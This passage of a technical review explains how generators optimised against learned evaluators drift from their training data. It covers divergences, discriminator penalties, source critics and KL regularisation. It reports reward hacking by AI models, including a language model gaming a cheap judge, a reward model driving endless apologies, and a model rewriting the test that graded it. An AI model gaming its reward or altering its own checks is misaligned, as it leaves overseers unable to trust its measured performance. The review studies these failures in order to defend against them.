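# Keeping an Optimised Generator Near Its Training Data: Discriminator Penalties, Their Alternatives and Their Cost in Exploration

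## Why optimising against a learned evaluator goes wrong away from its training data

A generator is a model or search procedure that produces outputs such as sentences, pictures or candidate drug molecules. The true objective, meaning the quality developers want to improve, is usually slow or expensive to measure. For example, a chemist has to synthesise and test each molecule, and a company has to pay people to read answers. Developers therefore usually collect a limited number of these measurements, fit a second model to them, and use that model to score everything the generator produces. This second model is a learned evaluator, which language-model researchers call a reward model and engineers call a surrogate objective.

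Optimising against a learned evaluator works while the generator's outputs resemble the evaluator's training examples. But optimisation tends to move the outputs away from those examples, to where the evaluator's scores are unreliable. One remedy is to keep the generator close to a reference distribution, which may be a dataset of real examples or the outputs of an earlier model. This can involve training a discriminator, a classifier that learns to tell reference examples from generated ones, and penalising the generator for outputs that the discriminator identifies as generated.

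### Reward hacking in text, images and molecules

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, trained an eight-billion-parameter language model to answer medical questions. A cheap language model graded each answer against a written list of criteria, and the grade served as the reward. Every 20 training steps, both this judge and a stronger, more expensive one graded answers to a separate set of questions. At first the two scores rose together. Around step 240, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% and began to fall, while the cheap judge's score kept rising to 72%. The paper acknowledges that the stronger judge is fallible. But a fixed difference in strictness would lower its scores throughout, so it can't explain why they fell while the cheap judge's rose.

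Reward hacking occurs when the evaluator's score rises while the true objective falls. It is also called "reward gaming", "overoptimisation" and, in the review of engineering design by Kim, Gu and Yuan (2025), *Offline Model-Based Optimization*, "objective hacking". *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a crude case in which a reward model had learned to score apologies highly, and the language model kept apologising until training collapsed.

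The problem is easy to see in image generators. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained one image generator against several evaluators. Training on HPS, a model of which pictures people prefer, raised the HPS score but produced vivid, over-saturated scenes that matched their prompts less well. Training on each evaluator also introduced flaws such as warped tennis rackets and duplicated limbs. To find out why these flaws did not lower the scores, they tested evaluators on 202 pairs of pictures, each with one clean picture and one visibly flawed one. HPS ranked the clean picture higher in 108 pairs (53%), barely above the 50% expected by chance, and the best of the existing evaluators reached 68%.

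In molecule design the harm is harder to see. Medina and Janet (2026), in *Uncertainty-aware reinforcement learning for chemical language models*, fitted one predictor of drug activity to 800 molecules and a stronger one to about 36,000, then optimised a generator against the weaker predictor. The weaker predictor's scores rose strongly, but the stronger predictor's did not. The gap averaged about 0.9 units on a logarithmic scale, roughly an eightfold error in potency, and it widened as training went on. This is a mild form of hacking, since the stronger predictor's scores stalled instead of falling, and that predictor is itself only a model of the true activity. *Automated patent extraction powers generative modeling in focused chemical spaces* (2023) likens a generator in this position to an adversarial attack on the areas that the predictor's training data covers poorly.

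### Why accuracy on average is not enough

An evaluator that does well on held-out examples can still be a poor target for optimisation, as Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues (2022) show in *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation*. They worked with Sudoku grids, whose validity a program can check. Their first classifier learned to recognise valid grids from examples that all ended in the digit 1, and it was 96.5% accurate on held-out examples of the same kind. It wrongly accepted only one of 1,000 invalid grids ending in 1, but 659 of 1,000 invalid grids ending in other digits. When a generator was optimised against this classifier, its grids scored above 0.8 on average, but fewer than 10% of them were valid.

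In another experiment, they planted 500 invalid grids marked as valid in a dataset of a million labelled grids. All 500 ended in 7, and no other grid in the dataset did. The classifier scored 99.3% on held-out examples, but about 85% of the optimised generator's grids ended in 7, and the share of valid grids never reached 15%. A generator that only imitated the positive examples, including the planted errors, produced valid grids 74.7% of the time.

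Held-out accuracy measures an evaluator's average performance on the data, but optimisation selects the outputs that score highest. An output can score highly because it is good or because the evaluator overestimates it. Suppose a thousand candidates are equally good, and the evaluator's errors are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one point. The top score will be too high by about 3.2 points on average, or about 4.9 points with a million candidates. Searching more candidates therefore makes the top score less reliable, even among outputs like the training data. Errors are usually larger away from that data, so the largest overestimates, and with them the top-scoring candidates, tend to be found there. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that good prediction under the distribution that trained the reward model does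 not guarantee good prediction under the distribution that the optimised policy induces.

In a controlled test, however, Medina and Janet added random noise to a chemical property that software can compute exactly, with more noise the farther a molecule lay from a training set. The generator drifted back towards the data without any penalty, though far more slowly when it started a long way off. They attributed this to the unstable learning signal in noisy regions. A trained network's errors are probably worse in this respect because they are systematic. The network consistently overrates the same kinds of molecule, so a generator can learn to produce them.

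Probably approximately correct (PAC) learning is the standard guarantee that a fitted function will, with high probability, be close to the true one on average. *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews proofs by Balkanski, Singer and others that this guarantee is too weak for optimisation. Some families of convex functions, with values between 0 and 1, are PAC-learnable and easy to minimise with full access. Yet no algorithm using polynomially many samples can guarantee a value much closer to the minimum than one half. The location of the minimum depends on a hidden grouping of the variables, which samples almost never reveal even though they reveal nearly everything else.

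The result that no algorithm can guarantee a near-optimal design in general also applies to algorithms that stay near the data. A constrained algorithm must aim for a weaker guarantee or rely on the problem being easier than the worst case. More encouragingly, Qian and colleagues also prove that for several classes of problem, it is enough for the evaluator to be accurate at the points the optimiser visits. A developer can therefore try to make the evaluator accurate at those points or, as the penalties discussed here do, keep the optimiser where the evaluator is already accurate.

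### A worked example

Let a design be a single number x between 0 and 14, and let its true quality be x(14−x). Quality rises to 49 at x = 7 and falls back to 0 at x = 14. The developer does not know this and has measurements only for designs spread evenly between 0 and 4. The best straight line through them is about 10x + 2.67. It fits the data very well, with an error of at most 2.67, and accounts for about 99% of the variation in quality.

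| Design x | Predicted quality | True quality |
|---|---|---|
| 4 (edge of the data) | 42.7 | 40 |
| 7 | 72.7 | 49 |
| 10 | 102.7 | 40 |
| 14 | 142.7 | 0 |

Unconstrained optimisation picks x = 14, which has a predicted quality of 143 but a true quality of 0, as bad as the worst design in the dataset. An optimiser confined to the data stops at x = 4 and gets a true quality of 40, equal to the best design already measured. This is safe, but it misses the 49 available at x = 7, and every design between x = 4 and x = 10 is better than the one at x = 4.

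A softer constraint subtracts a penalty of λ(x−4)² from the prediction once x passes 4. The regularisation strength, λ, is the weight on staying near the reference relative to the evaluator's score. The optimum is then at x = 4 + 5/λ. Setting λ to 5/3 puts it at the true best. If λ is below 5/6, the optimiser overshoots 10 and the result is worse than if it had never left the data. A very large λ keeps it near 4. The right λ can't be determined from the fitted line, because it depends on the true quality beyond x = 4. Yao, Gardner and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Adversarial Model-Based Optimization via Source Critic Regularization*, describe the same dilemma in real design tasks, where too weak a penalty leaves the estimates unreliable and too strong a penalty prevents the search from exploring.

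The toy case is unfair in that a developer who had fitted a parabola would have recovered the true curve exactly. With molecules or essays, nobody knows the right family of curves in advance.

### Measuring distance from the reference

Defining "near the data" for real outputs means comparing probability distributions. A divergence is a number that is zero when two distributions are identical and positive when they differ. Its value may change if the two distributions are swapped. Here P is the reference distribution and Q is the generator's.

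The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence averages the logarithm of a density ratio, that is, of how much likelier an output is under one distribution than under the other. Forward KL takes the average over the reference:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · log[P(x)/Q(x)]

Reverse KL takes it over the generator's own outputs:

KL(Q‖P) = Σ Q(x) · log[Q(x)/P(x)]

Forward and reverse KL are named here as in *On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions* (2026), with P fixed and Q optimised. Forward KL becomes infinite if the generator gives no probability to something the reference contains, so minimising it tends to make the generator cover every kind of output, or "mode", in the reference. Reverse KL penalises outputs that are unlikely under the reference more than omissions, so minimising it tends to make the generator settle on a few modes. It does still penalise collapse to a single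 mode, although *TMPO* (2026) says a policy can collapse this way without penalty. If the reference is split evenly between two outputs and the generator produces only one, reverse KL is log 2, about 0.69, and forward KL is infinite. Covering every mode is not always desirable. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) found reverse KL better for training on mathematics, probably because forward KL kept the answers more varied than was useful.

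The chi-squared divergence squares the differences and divides by the reference probability:

χ²(Q‖P) = Σ [Q(x) − P(x)]² / P(x)

Chi-squared divergence penalises outputs that are rare in the reference and common in the generator much more heavily than reverse KL does. An output with reference probability 0.001 that the generator now produces half the time adds about 3 to reverse KL and about 249 to chi-squared.

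All of these compare probabilities output by output and ignore whether two different outputs are similar. Wasserstein distance does take similarity into account. It is the least average distance over which one would have to move probability to turn one distribution into the other:

W₁(P, Q) = min over γ of E[d(x, y)], with (x, y) drawn from γ

Here γ is any way of pairing outputs x from P with outputs y from Q, and d is the distance between x and y. If every reference design is at x = 4, a generator that always produces 5 is at Wasserstein distance 1 and one that always produces 14 is at distance 10, whereas KL is infinite for both. Wasserstein distance requires choosing d, which is easy for numbers and much harder for sentences.

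### Reinforcement learning and adversarial networks

In reinforcement learning, a model in some state takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. The policy is the rule that assigns probabilities to the actions in each state. For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and an action is the next token (a word or piece of a word). Training draws outputs from the current policy, scores them, and raises the probability of those that score above average. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which Yang and colleagues used in their medical experiment, takes that average over a group of answers to the same prompt. Each update changes the policy, and therefore changes which outputs the evaluator has to score accurately.

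A policy's occupancy measure is the distribution of states and actions it visits over time. This distribution matters because a policy's return, the suitably scaled total of its rewards, equals the average reward over it (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024, *Correlated Proxies*). Two policies can choose nearly the same actions and still reach very different states. For example, a driver who holds the wheel one degree further left than another makes nearly the same choice at every moment but soon leaves the road.

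A generative adversarial network (GAN), introduced by Ian Goodfellow and colleagues in 2014, trains a generator and a discriminator in alternation. The discriminator learns to tell real examples from generated ones, and the generator learns to produce examples that the discriminator misclassifies. If training converges, the generator reproduces the distribution of the real data, but training often fails to converge. Yao and colleagues list unstable training and mode collapse, in which the generator produces only a few kinds of output, as persistent weaknesses. The later Wasserstein GAN replaces the discriminator with a source critic, a network of limited slope whose scores estimate Wasserstein distance.

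A GAN's generator is trained only to produce examples that resemble real ones. With a discriminator penalty, the generator is also trained to raise the evaluator's score, and the need to resemble real examples limits its search for high scores. This limit is principled because an ideal discriminator's output depends only on the density ratio between real and generated examples.

### Close to the data or close to an earlier model

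Papers often recommend staying "in distribution" without specifying which distribution. It may be that of a dataset of real examples or that of an earlier version of the generator, typically the pretrained model where optimisation started. An earlier language model gives a probability for any text, so a KL penalty can compare that probability directly with the current generator's. A dataset provides only samples, so comparing the generator with it requires something like a discriminator. The two distributions also differ because a pretrained model imitates its data imperfectly.

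In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) combine a discriminator and a KL penalty in a single objective. An answer that passes an automatic check receives as its reward the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a human wrote it, while the KL term penalises departure from the starting model. They report that the KL term is generally less effective than the discriminator at keeping outputs varied and structured like human work.

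An earlier model can also fail as an anchor because reverse KL is an average over the generator's own outputs. Once optimisation has made those outputs unlike the training data, the penalty relies on the earlier model's probabilities in a region where that model, too, had little training. *Data-regularized Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models at Scale* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) identifies this problem and reports one run under a heavy penalty in which the measured KL held steady while noise textures gradually appeared in the generated videos. The paper's alternative is a forward KL computed on data. However, forward KL can stay low even when some of the generator's outputs are rubbish. A generator that puts 90% of its probability on a faithful copy of the data and 10% on rubbish incurs a forward KL of only about 0.11.

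For image generators that build a picture in many small steps, the usual KL penalty compares the steps. Passaro, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models*, point out that this penalises the generator for changing its steps even when the distribution of finished pictures stays exactly the same. In its exact form, the stepwise penalty is an upper bound on the KL divergence between the distributions of finished pictures, so it can prevent harmless changes.

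The region that matters is the one where the evaluator is accurate, and neither reference matches it exactly. When a reward model learns from people's ratings of an earlier language model's answers, that region largely coincides with the earlier model's outputs. The match may be less close when a company optimises a pretrained image generator against an evaluator from elsewhere.

### Offline and online

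In the offline case, the developer works from a fixed set of measurements until the search is over. Laboratory tests of molecules are often too expensive to repeat at every step, and trying many drug doses on one patient could be dangerous. In the online case, the developer can measure some of the generator's new outputs and refit the evaluator, which corrects overestimates where they arise. In *Active Learning Enables Generation of Molecules that Advance the Known Pareto Front*, Antoniuk, Li and colleagues (2025) retrained their property predictor on new quantum-chemical simulations during the search. Their generator reached properties up to 0.44 standard deviations beyond the range of the original data, while the single-pass methods they compared it with stayed within that range.

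Refreshing the evaluator does not fully solve the problem. Pang and colleagues note the cost of collecting enough expert labels for enough rounds, and according to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), repeated refreshing reduces overoptimisation only under particular choices of how to update the model and which data to carry over. The word "online" can also mislead. Reinforcement-learning researchers apply it to any training on fresh outputs from the current policy, so training a language model on its own new answers counts as online even when the reward model scoring them is frozen.

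When new labels are scarce, developers constrain the generator instead, and most of their methods belong to three overlapping families. Discriminator penalties, including those based on a source critic, use a model trained on samples to recognise generated outputs, and penalise the features that identify them as generated. KL penalties increase as the generator's probabilities diverge from those of an earlier model. Behaviour regularisation, from offline reinforcement learning, keeps a policy close to the one that produced the dataset.

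## How a discriminator is turned into a penalty

A discriminator estimates the probability that an output came from the reference data rather than the generator. Developers turn this estimate into a penalty by choosing a formula that converts it into a reward and a way to combine that reward with the evaluator's score. Both choices affect how strongly the penalty discourages unfamiliar outputs, including good ones.

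### The optimal discriminator

Let ρ(x) be the probability of output x in the reference data and π(x) its probability under the generator (P and Q in the previous section). In the set-up that Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) introduced in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, the discriminator D gives each output a number between 0 and 1, and training maximises

E_ρ[log D(x)] + E_π[log(1 − D(x))]

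If D can take any value at any output, each output can be treated separately. Output x contributes ρ(x) log D(x) + π(x) log(1 − D(x)). Setting the derivative with respect to D(x) to zero gives ρ(x)/D(x) = π(x)/(1 − D(x)), and therefore

D*(x) = ρ(x) / [ρ(x) + π(x)]

The logit of a probability is the logarithm of its odds, log[D/(1 − D)]. For the optimal discriminator the sum in the denominator cancels:

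logit D*(x) = log[ρ(x)/π(x)]

The logit is thus the log density ratio, as Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu (2019) note in *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods*. A developer can obtain it without knowing ρ or π, using only an equal number of samples from each. Unequal numbers would shift every logit by a constant.

This makes it possible to estimate a divergence from samples alone. Reverse KL is the average of −logit D* over the generator's outputs, and the chi-squared divergence is the average of (1 − D*)/D* over the same outputs, minus 1. Both are f-divergences, which average a convex function f of the density ratio. Ghasemipour and colleagues describe a way to estimate any f-divergence by training a network T to maximise E_ρ[T(x)] − E_π[f*(T(x))], where f* is the convex conjugate of f. The maximum possible value is the divergence itself, so any T short of the optimum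 underestimates it.

### An example with three types of output

Suppose 50% of an assistant's reference answers are short, 45% are long and 5% are apologies. A reward model scores apologies too highly, and after some training the generator apologises 80% of the time.

| Output | Data ρ | Generator π | D* | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.83 | 1.61 |
| Long answer | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.82 | 1.50 |
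| Apology | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.06 | −2.77 |

The reverse KL divergence is 0.10 × (−1.61) + 0.10 × (−1.50) + 0.80 × 2.77, or 1.91 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The chi-squared divergence is 11.8, and apologies contribute 11.25 of that.

A real discriminator is only approximately optimal, and small errors matter most where D is close to zero. If the discriminator assigned 0.03 to apologies instead of 0.06, the KL estimate would rise from 1.91 to 2.47, but the chi-squared estimate would double to 24.9. *Deep Latent-Variable Models for Text Generation* (2022) shows that, with the standard training objective, an imperfect discriminator gives only a lower bound on the divergence that the objective measures, so an undertrained one understates how far the generator has drifted.

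### Which reward implies which divergence

The table lists four common or natural formulas for the reward, with m = (ρ + π)/2 denoting the even mixture of the two distributions. When the discriminator is optimal, the generator's average reward is a constant minus a multiple of the divergence in the last column.

| Reward | Short | Long | Apology | Range of the reward | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
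| log D | −0.18 | −0.20 | −2.83 | below 0, no lower limit | KL(π‖ρ) − KL(π‖m) |
| −log(1 − D) | 1.79 | 1.70 | 0.06 | above 0, no upper limit | KL(π‖m), one side of Jensen–Shannon |
| logit D | 1.61 | 1.50 | −2.77 | no limit either way | KL(π‖ρ), reverse KL |
| D | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.06 | 0 to 1 | Vincze–Le Cam, Σ(ρ − π)²/(ρ + π) |

The Jensen–Shannon divergence is the average of KL(ρ‖m) and KL(π‖m), and is at most log 2. The Vincze–Le Cam divergence is at most 2. The divergences for log D and the logit have no upper limit.

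The lower limit of the reward matters most for a penalty. For an output that never occurs in the data, log D and the logit both fall to minus infinity, which effectively bans it. The other two rewards fall only to zero, so a high enough evaluator score can make up for the reward lost on a novel output. This leaves more room for both exploration and reward hacking.

The sign of the reward can also matter. Log D is always negative, while −log(1 − D) and D are always positive. When each output gets a single reward and training compares it with the average, adding a constant to every reward changes nothing. But when a policy collects a reward at every step and can affect how long an episode lasts, positive rewards favour long episodes and negative rewards favour short ones.

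Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) observed this bias in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, for which they trained more than 500,000 agents on ten simulated control tasks. In tasks where the episode ended if the robot fell over, −log(1 − D) did much better than the other rewards. This advantage disappeared once they added an artificial state in which every episode continued after its usual end, which means that much of the apparent imitation came from rewarding the robot for staying upright.

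The divergence in the last column describes the average reward after the discriminator has adjusted to the generator. But each generator update holds the discriminator fixed, so it may reduce a different divergence. For the logit, the two are the same. For −log(1 − D), the update reduces the whole Jensen–Shannon divergence, not just one of its two KL terms, because small changes to an optimal discriminator do not affect the value of its own objective. This is why Orsini and colleagues list that reward under Jensen–Shannon while Damani and colleagues list it under one KL term, and both are right. By the same calculation, updates on D reduce the other term, KL(ρ‖m), and updates on log D reduce reverse KL minus twice Jensen–Shannon.

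The difference can be large. To minimise forward KL, Ghasemipour and colleagues proposed the reward −h·exp(h), where h is the logit. In the example, this reward is −8.05 for short answers, −6.77 for long answers and +0.17 for apologies. The average is −1.34, which equals minus the forward KL, yet the next update would make apologies more common. Ghasemipour and colleagues describe the reward as covering the data from the outside inwards, and it worked well in their own tests. Orsini and colleagues found it much worse than the alternatives and suspected that the cause was the very large values the exponential can produce.

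### Source critics

If every reference design is at x = 4, as in the earlier illustration of Wasserstein distance, an optimal discriminator gives a score of 0 to generated designs at both x = 5 and x = 14. A source critic, which estimates that distance, gives them different scores.

Computing Wasserstein distance directly means searching over every way γ of pairing real outputs x with generated outputs y. The critic replaces this with a search over functions. Take any function c with a slope of at most 1, meaning that c(x) and c(y) never differ by more than the distance d(x, y). Then for every pairing,

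E_ρ[c(x)] − E_π[c(y)] = E_γ[c(x) − c(y)] ≤ E_γ[d(x, y)]

The left side does not depend on the pairing, so it cannot exceed the cost of the cheapest one, which is the Wasserstein distance. The Kantorovich–Rubinstein theorem adds that the best c reaches this limit:

W₁(ρ, π) = max over c with slope ≤ 1 of E_ρ[c(x)] − E_π[c(x)]

A source critic is a network trained to be this c. With the data at 4, c(x) = −x gives a gap of 1 for a generator at 5 and 10 for a generator at 14. These values indicate which way an optimiser should move, whereas the discriminator gives zero for both generators. Yao and colleagues penalise each design z by its contribution to the distance, E_ρ[c(x)] − c(z).

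Without the limit on slope, the critic could make the gap arbitrarily large by scaling up its scores. Early versions enforced the limit by clipping the network's weights. Later ones added a gradient penalty, which raises the critic's loss when its slope departs from a target, as Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2020) describe in *Improving GAN Training with Probability Ratio Clipping and Sample Reweighting*. Spectral normalisation instead divides each layer's weights by the largest factor by which the layer can stretch its input.

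To define the distance between molecules, Yao and colleagues use a network that encodes each molecule as a point in a continuous space, and measure the distance between the points. Two molecules that are close in this space may behave very differently in the laboratory, and the critic will then underestimate the risk of moving from one to the other.

### Historical origins

In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues proved that with an optimal discriminator, the generator's objective in the original generative adversarial network is twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the data and generator distributions, minus log 4. This objective is lowest only when the generator matches the data distribution exactly, and the optimal discriminator then outputs one half everywhere.

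Two years later, Ho and Ermon (2016) applied the idea to behaviour in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*. Behavioural cloning, the usual way to imitate an expert, trained a policy to predict the expert's action in each state. Small errors take the policy into states the expert never visited, where it makes larger errors. The main alternative, inverse reinforcement learning, is slow because it infers a cost function that explains the expert's choices and then trains a policy on it. Ho and Ermon proved that this two-stage procedure amounts to bringing the policy's occupancy measure (how often it visits each state and takes each action there) close to the expert's. Training the policy against a discriminator of state-action pairs can do that directly. *Risk-Sensitive Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2018) describes a successor that uses Wasserstein distance.

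Ghasemipour and colleagues later tested why adversarial imitation beats cloning. With four demonstrations of a simulated running robot, cloning scored −62, a discriminator reward based on reverse KL scored 8,043 and one based on forward KL scored 7,924. They attributed the advantage to matching the states the expert visits, since both directions of KL did well.

In 2021, Xue Bin Peng and colleagues introduced adversarial motion priors for animating simulated characters. One reward measured progress on a task, such as moving towards a target. A discriminator trained on motion-capture clips gave a second reward for natural movement. They trained the character to maximise a weighted sum of the two. This is close to the modern discriminator penalty, although their task reward was a hand-written formula and they used the discriminator to improve style.

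### Sum, product and constraint

A weighted sum adds λ times the discriminator's reward to the evaluator's score, where λ is the regularisation strength. Suppose the reward model in the earlier example overrates apologies by 2 points relative to short answers of equal quality. If the discriminator's reward is its logit, the two differ by 4.38 at that stage of training, so any λ above 0.46 makes short answers score higher. If the reward is D itself, they differ by only 0.77, so λ has to exceed 2.6. Two values of D can never differ by more than 1, so a penalty based on D cannot offset an overestimate larger than λ, however good the discriminator is.

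Source critics have a different weakness in a weighted sum, because their slope is limited. In the previous section's worked example, predicted quality rose by 10 for every unit of x, and the data ended at x = 4. Beyond that point, a critic with a slope of 1 adds a penalty of λ per unit. The penalty always outweighs the predicted gain if λ is above 10, but if λ is below 10 the gain is always larger and the optimiser goes to x = 14. No value of λ makes it stop at the true best design, x = 7.

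Damani and colleagues multiply the two signals, a pass-or-fail reward and D, which they chose because it is positive and bounded. A wrong answer then earns nothing however human it looks, and there is no λ to tune. The logit would not work here because it can be negative. A correct apology would earn −2.77 and an incorrect one 0, so the generator would do better by failing the check. Multiplying also goes wrong when the evaluator's scores can be negative, because a low D then moves a bad score closer to zero.

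They compared sum and product directly and found little difference for repairing faulty programs. In an arithmetic task where the model could rewrite the test that graded it, the product did substantially better, because under a sum the model could still earn the reward for passing the test with answers that the discriminator had classified as cheating. The product protects less when the evaluator's score is continuous. In the example, D is 14 times higher for short answers than for apologies, so an evaluator that overrated apologies by a factor of 15 would still outweigh the discriminator.

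A constrained method maximises the evaluator's score while keeping the distance within a set limit. Yao and colleagues require each design's critic score to be at least the average score of the real examples. This is strict, since some of the real examples must fall below that average. The standard way to solve such a problem is to subtract λ times the violation from the score, raising λ while the design breaks the limit and lowering it when the design is inside it. The formula looks like a weighted sum, but the developer chooses the distance limit and the algorithm finds λ. This helps because a suitable λ depends on the evaluator's units, but a suitable distance limit doesn't. Yao and colleagues recompute λ throughout the search and call the method adaptive source critic regularisation. For neural networks the problem is not convex, so the λ version may not solve the original problem exactly.

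### The training loop

The details vary, but a typical loop for a language model, with the settings that Damani and colleagues used, goes as follows.

1. Start with two copies of the same model and add a classification layer to one of them, which becomes the discriminator. Train it alone for 20 steps.
2. Sample 128 prompts and have the generator write eight answers to each.
3. Score every answer with the evaluator and the discriminator, and combine the two scores.
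4. Update the discriminator on human answers and an equal number of generated ones. When the reward is a product, only generated answers that passed the check are useful here, since the discriminator has no effect on the others.
5. Update the generator to make the answers with above-average rewards more likely.
6. Return to step 2 with the updated models.

The warm-up in step 1 prevents an untrained discriminator from damaging a good generator. When Orsini and colleagues began with policies that already imitated the expert fairly well, performance soon fell, which they put down to updates from randomly initialised networks. In step 5, an image generator can often learn from the discriminator's gradient, which indicates how to change each picture. Text consists of separate tokens, so a language model usually learns only from the reward's value.

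Step 4 has to continue throughout training. Training constrains D only on outputs that occur in the data or that the generator currently produces, so the formula for the optimal discriminator holds only for those outputs. If D were frozen, the generator could find outputs that D scores wrongly, as it could with any other learned evaluator. Even if D keeps training, it can detect a new form of hacking only after the generator has begun to produce it.

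Developers also cannot save the final discriminator and use it as a penalty elsewhere. *f-IRL* (2020) points out that after successful imitation D is one half everywhere, which leaves no reward to recover. Adding an evaluator's score changes this end point, because the generator settles where the incentive to raise the score balances the penalty. D then stays below one half for the outputs that the evaluator scores highly.

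In general, the loop is not guaranteed to settle. Goodfellow and colleagues proved convergence when the discriminator reaches its optimum at every step and the generator can represent any distribution. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the classical conditions for global convergence fail when both players are neural networks.

### When the discriminator is too accurate

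Early in training, or after a generator has drifted far, a discriminator can separate real from generated outputs almost perfectly. Every generated output then gets nearly the same reward, and the generator has little to learn from. For generators that use the discriminator's gradient, the size of that gradient depends on the reward formula. The gradient with respect to the logit is D for −log(1 − D) and 1 − D for log D, which gives 0.06 and 0.94 for the apologies in the example. Goodfellow and colleagues recommended log D early in training because of this larger gradient.

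Limiting the discriminator's slope helps when D itself is flat, whereas changing the formula does not. Under mild conditions, the limit makes the gradient at each generated output point towards a real one, a result that Wu and colleagues review and extend. Orsini and colleagues found that spectral normalisation was the best regulariser overall, but dropout and weight decay, which are standard in supervised learning, came close and did as well as the gradient penalty. The four easiest tasks needed no regulariser. Training the discriminator more slowly also helped. Without a regulariser acting inside the network, its best learning rate was 100 to 300 times lower than the policy's.

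Damani and colleagues also pause the discriminator's updates whenever its accuracy reaches 80%, which stabilises training but can weaken the penalty. In the apology example, the optimal discriminator is right 87.5% of the time on an even mix of real and generated answers, so pausing at 80% could stop it short of its optimum, and the penalty would then understate the drift. Goodfellow and colleagues warn of a further risk, that the generator can collapse to a few outputs if it trains too long without updates to the discriminator.

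### When the reward keeps moving

Ordinary reinforcement learning assumes a fixed reward. Here the same output can earn a different reward after every discriminator update, and part of the change is noise. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2023) studied this problem in *Internally Rewarded Reinforcement Learning*. Their discriminators guessed a label, such as which digit a picture showed, rather than separating real from generated outputs, but they trained alongside the policy in the same way. When the researchers replaced the discriminator with one that had already finished training, the policy learned faster and reached higher accuracy.

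Taking the logarithm of D amplifies noise where D is small. An error of 0.03 in D for apologies changes the reward log D by 0.4 to 0.7, which is up to a quarter of the gap between apologies and short answers. With D itself as the reward, the same error is 4% of the gap. Li and colleagues found that a linear reward, cut off at zero, gave faster and more stable learning than a logarithmic one on all their tasks. With the finished discriminator, the two rewards did about equally well, which supports their explanation that the linear reward helps by reducing noise.

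Other remedies slow the change. Wu and colleagues limit how far the generator can move in one update, using a second classifier that estimates how much more likely each output has become. They also give unconvincing fakes less weight in the discriminator's training. Replay buffers store earlier outputs and reuse them in training, so the discriminator can still detect earlier ways of fooling it if the generator returns to them. Damani and colleagues take half of each batch from recent outputs and half from the whole history of the run, and Orsini and colleagues got the best results from the largest buffers. But a discriminator trained this way compares the data with a mixture of past and present generators, so its logit no longer gives the exact density ratio for the current one.

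### Memorised data

A reference dataset is a finite sample. Ho and Ermon observe that an algorithm that matched it exactly would forbid every state and action missing from the sample, simply for lack of data. A discriminator that memorises its real examples has much the same effect, because it can classify anything else as generated, including good outputs from the same source as the data.

This happened in *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Żołna, Reed and colleagues, 2019), a study of simulated robot arms. The robot had to lift a red block with two other blocks nearby, and the researchers had 100 human demonstrations. The discriminator reached perfect accuracy by memorising the blocks' starting positions in those demonstrations. It scored them close to 1 but scored 25 further human demonstrations below one half, classifying them as the robot's. Developers can run the same check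 on any discriminator by setting aside some real examples. If the discriminator rejects them, outputs will be penalised simply for being new.

Varying the data makes memorising harder. Żołna and colleagues randomly cropped and rotated the images and changed their brightness. On the task with extra blocks, their best method earned about 180 out of a possible 200 with these changes and about 10 without them. Orsini and colleagues found that discriminators needed more regularisation and worked better when smaller if the demonstrations came from humans rather than trained agents. The best reward was also different, −log(1 − D) instead of the logit. The finding is tentative because only two of their tasks had human demonstrations, but most work on adversarial imitation had used only artificial ones.

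### Reliance on irrelevant cues

A discriminator uses any feature that separates the two sets of examples, whether or not it relates to quality. Żołna and colleagues explain why this problem gets worse as training succeeds. At first, a robot's clumsy movements are the easiest way to tell it from a human operator. As the robot improves, that difference fades, and the discriminator relies more on incidental features such as the colour of the gripper or the position of an unrelated object. The robot cannot change these, so the reward stops guiding it and its performance falls.

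General regularisation can't solve this, because the discriminator needs the positions of the blocks to assess the lifting. The researchers collected the first ten frames of each episode, which could differ only in irrelevant ways because neither the human nor the robot had done much yet. Whenever the discriminator could distinguish human from robot on these frames, they trained it not to. They also ended episodes early once the robot seemed to be succeeding, so that successful behaviour would still distinguish the human examples. The combination matched the human operators on four varied tasks. Standard adversarial imitation failed, and ending episodes early without the training on the first ten frames always did worse than the full method.

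Language models have an equivalent problem with length. When Damani and colleagues gave their discriminator whole stories, it relied heavily on their length, and the generator's stories swung between long and short during training. Giving the discriminator short descriptions of each story's plot, style and tone instead made training steadier and raised the evaluator's score. But the penalty then covers only what the descriptions mention, so the discriminator can't detect the generator exploiting the evaluator in ways that leave the description unchanged.

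## KL penalties and behaviour regularisation

Language model developers usually keep a generator near an earlier model by adding a KL penalty, which needs no discriminator. In offline reinforcement learning, the reference is a fixed dataset, and researchers have developed a wider range of methods, some of which use discriminators.

### The KL objective and its optimum

Let r(x, y) be the reward model's score for answer y to prompt x, and let π_ref be the reference, usually a frozen copy of the generator from before reinforcement learning. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard objective as

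maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x))

where β is the regularisation strength. The best possible generator is

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

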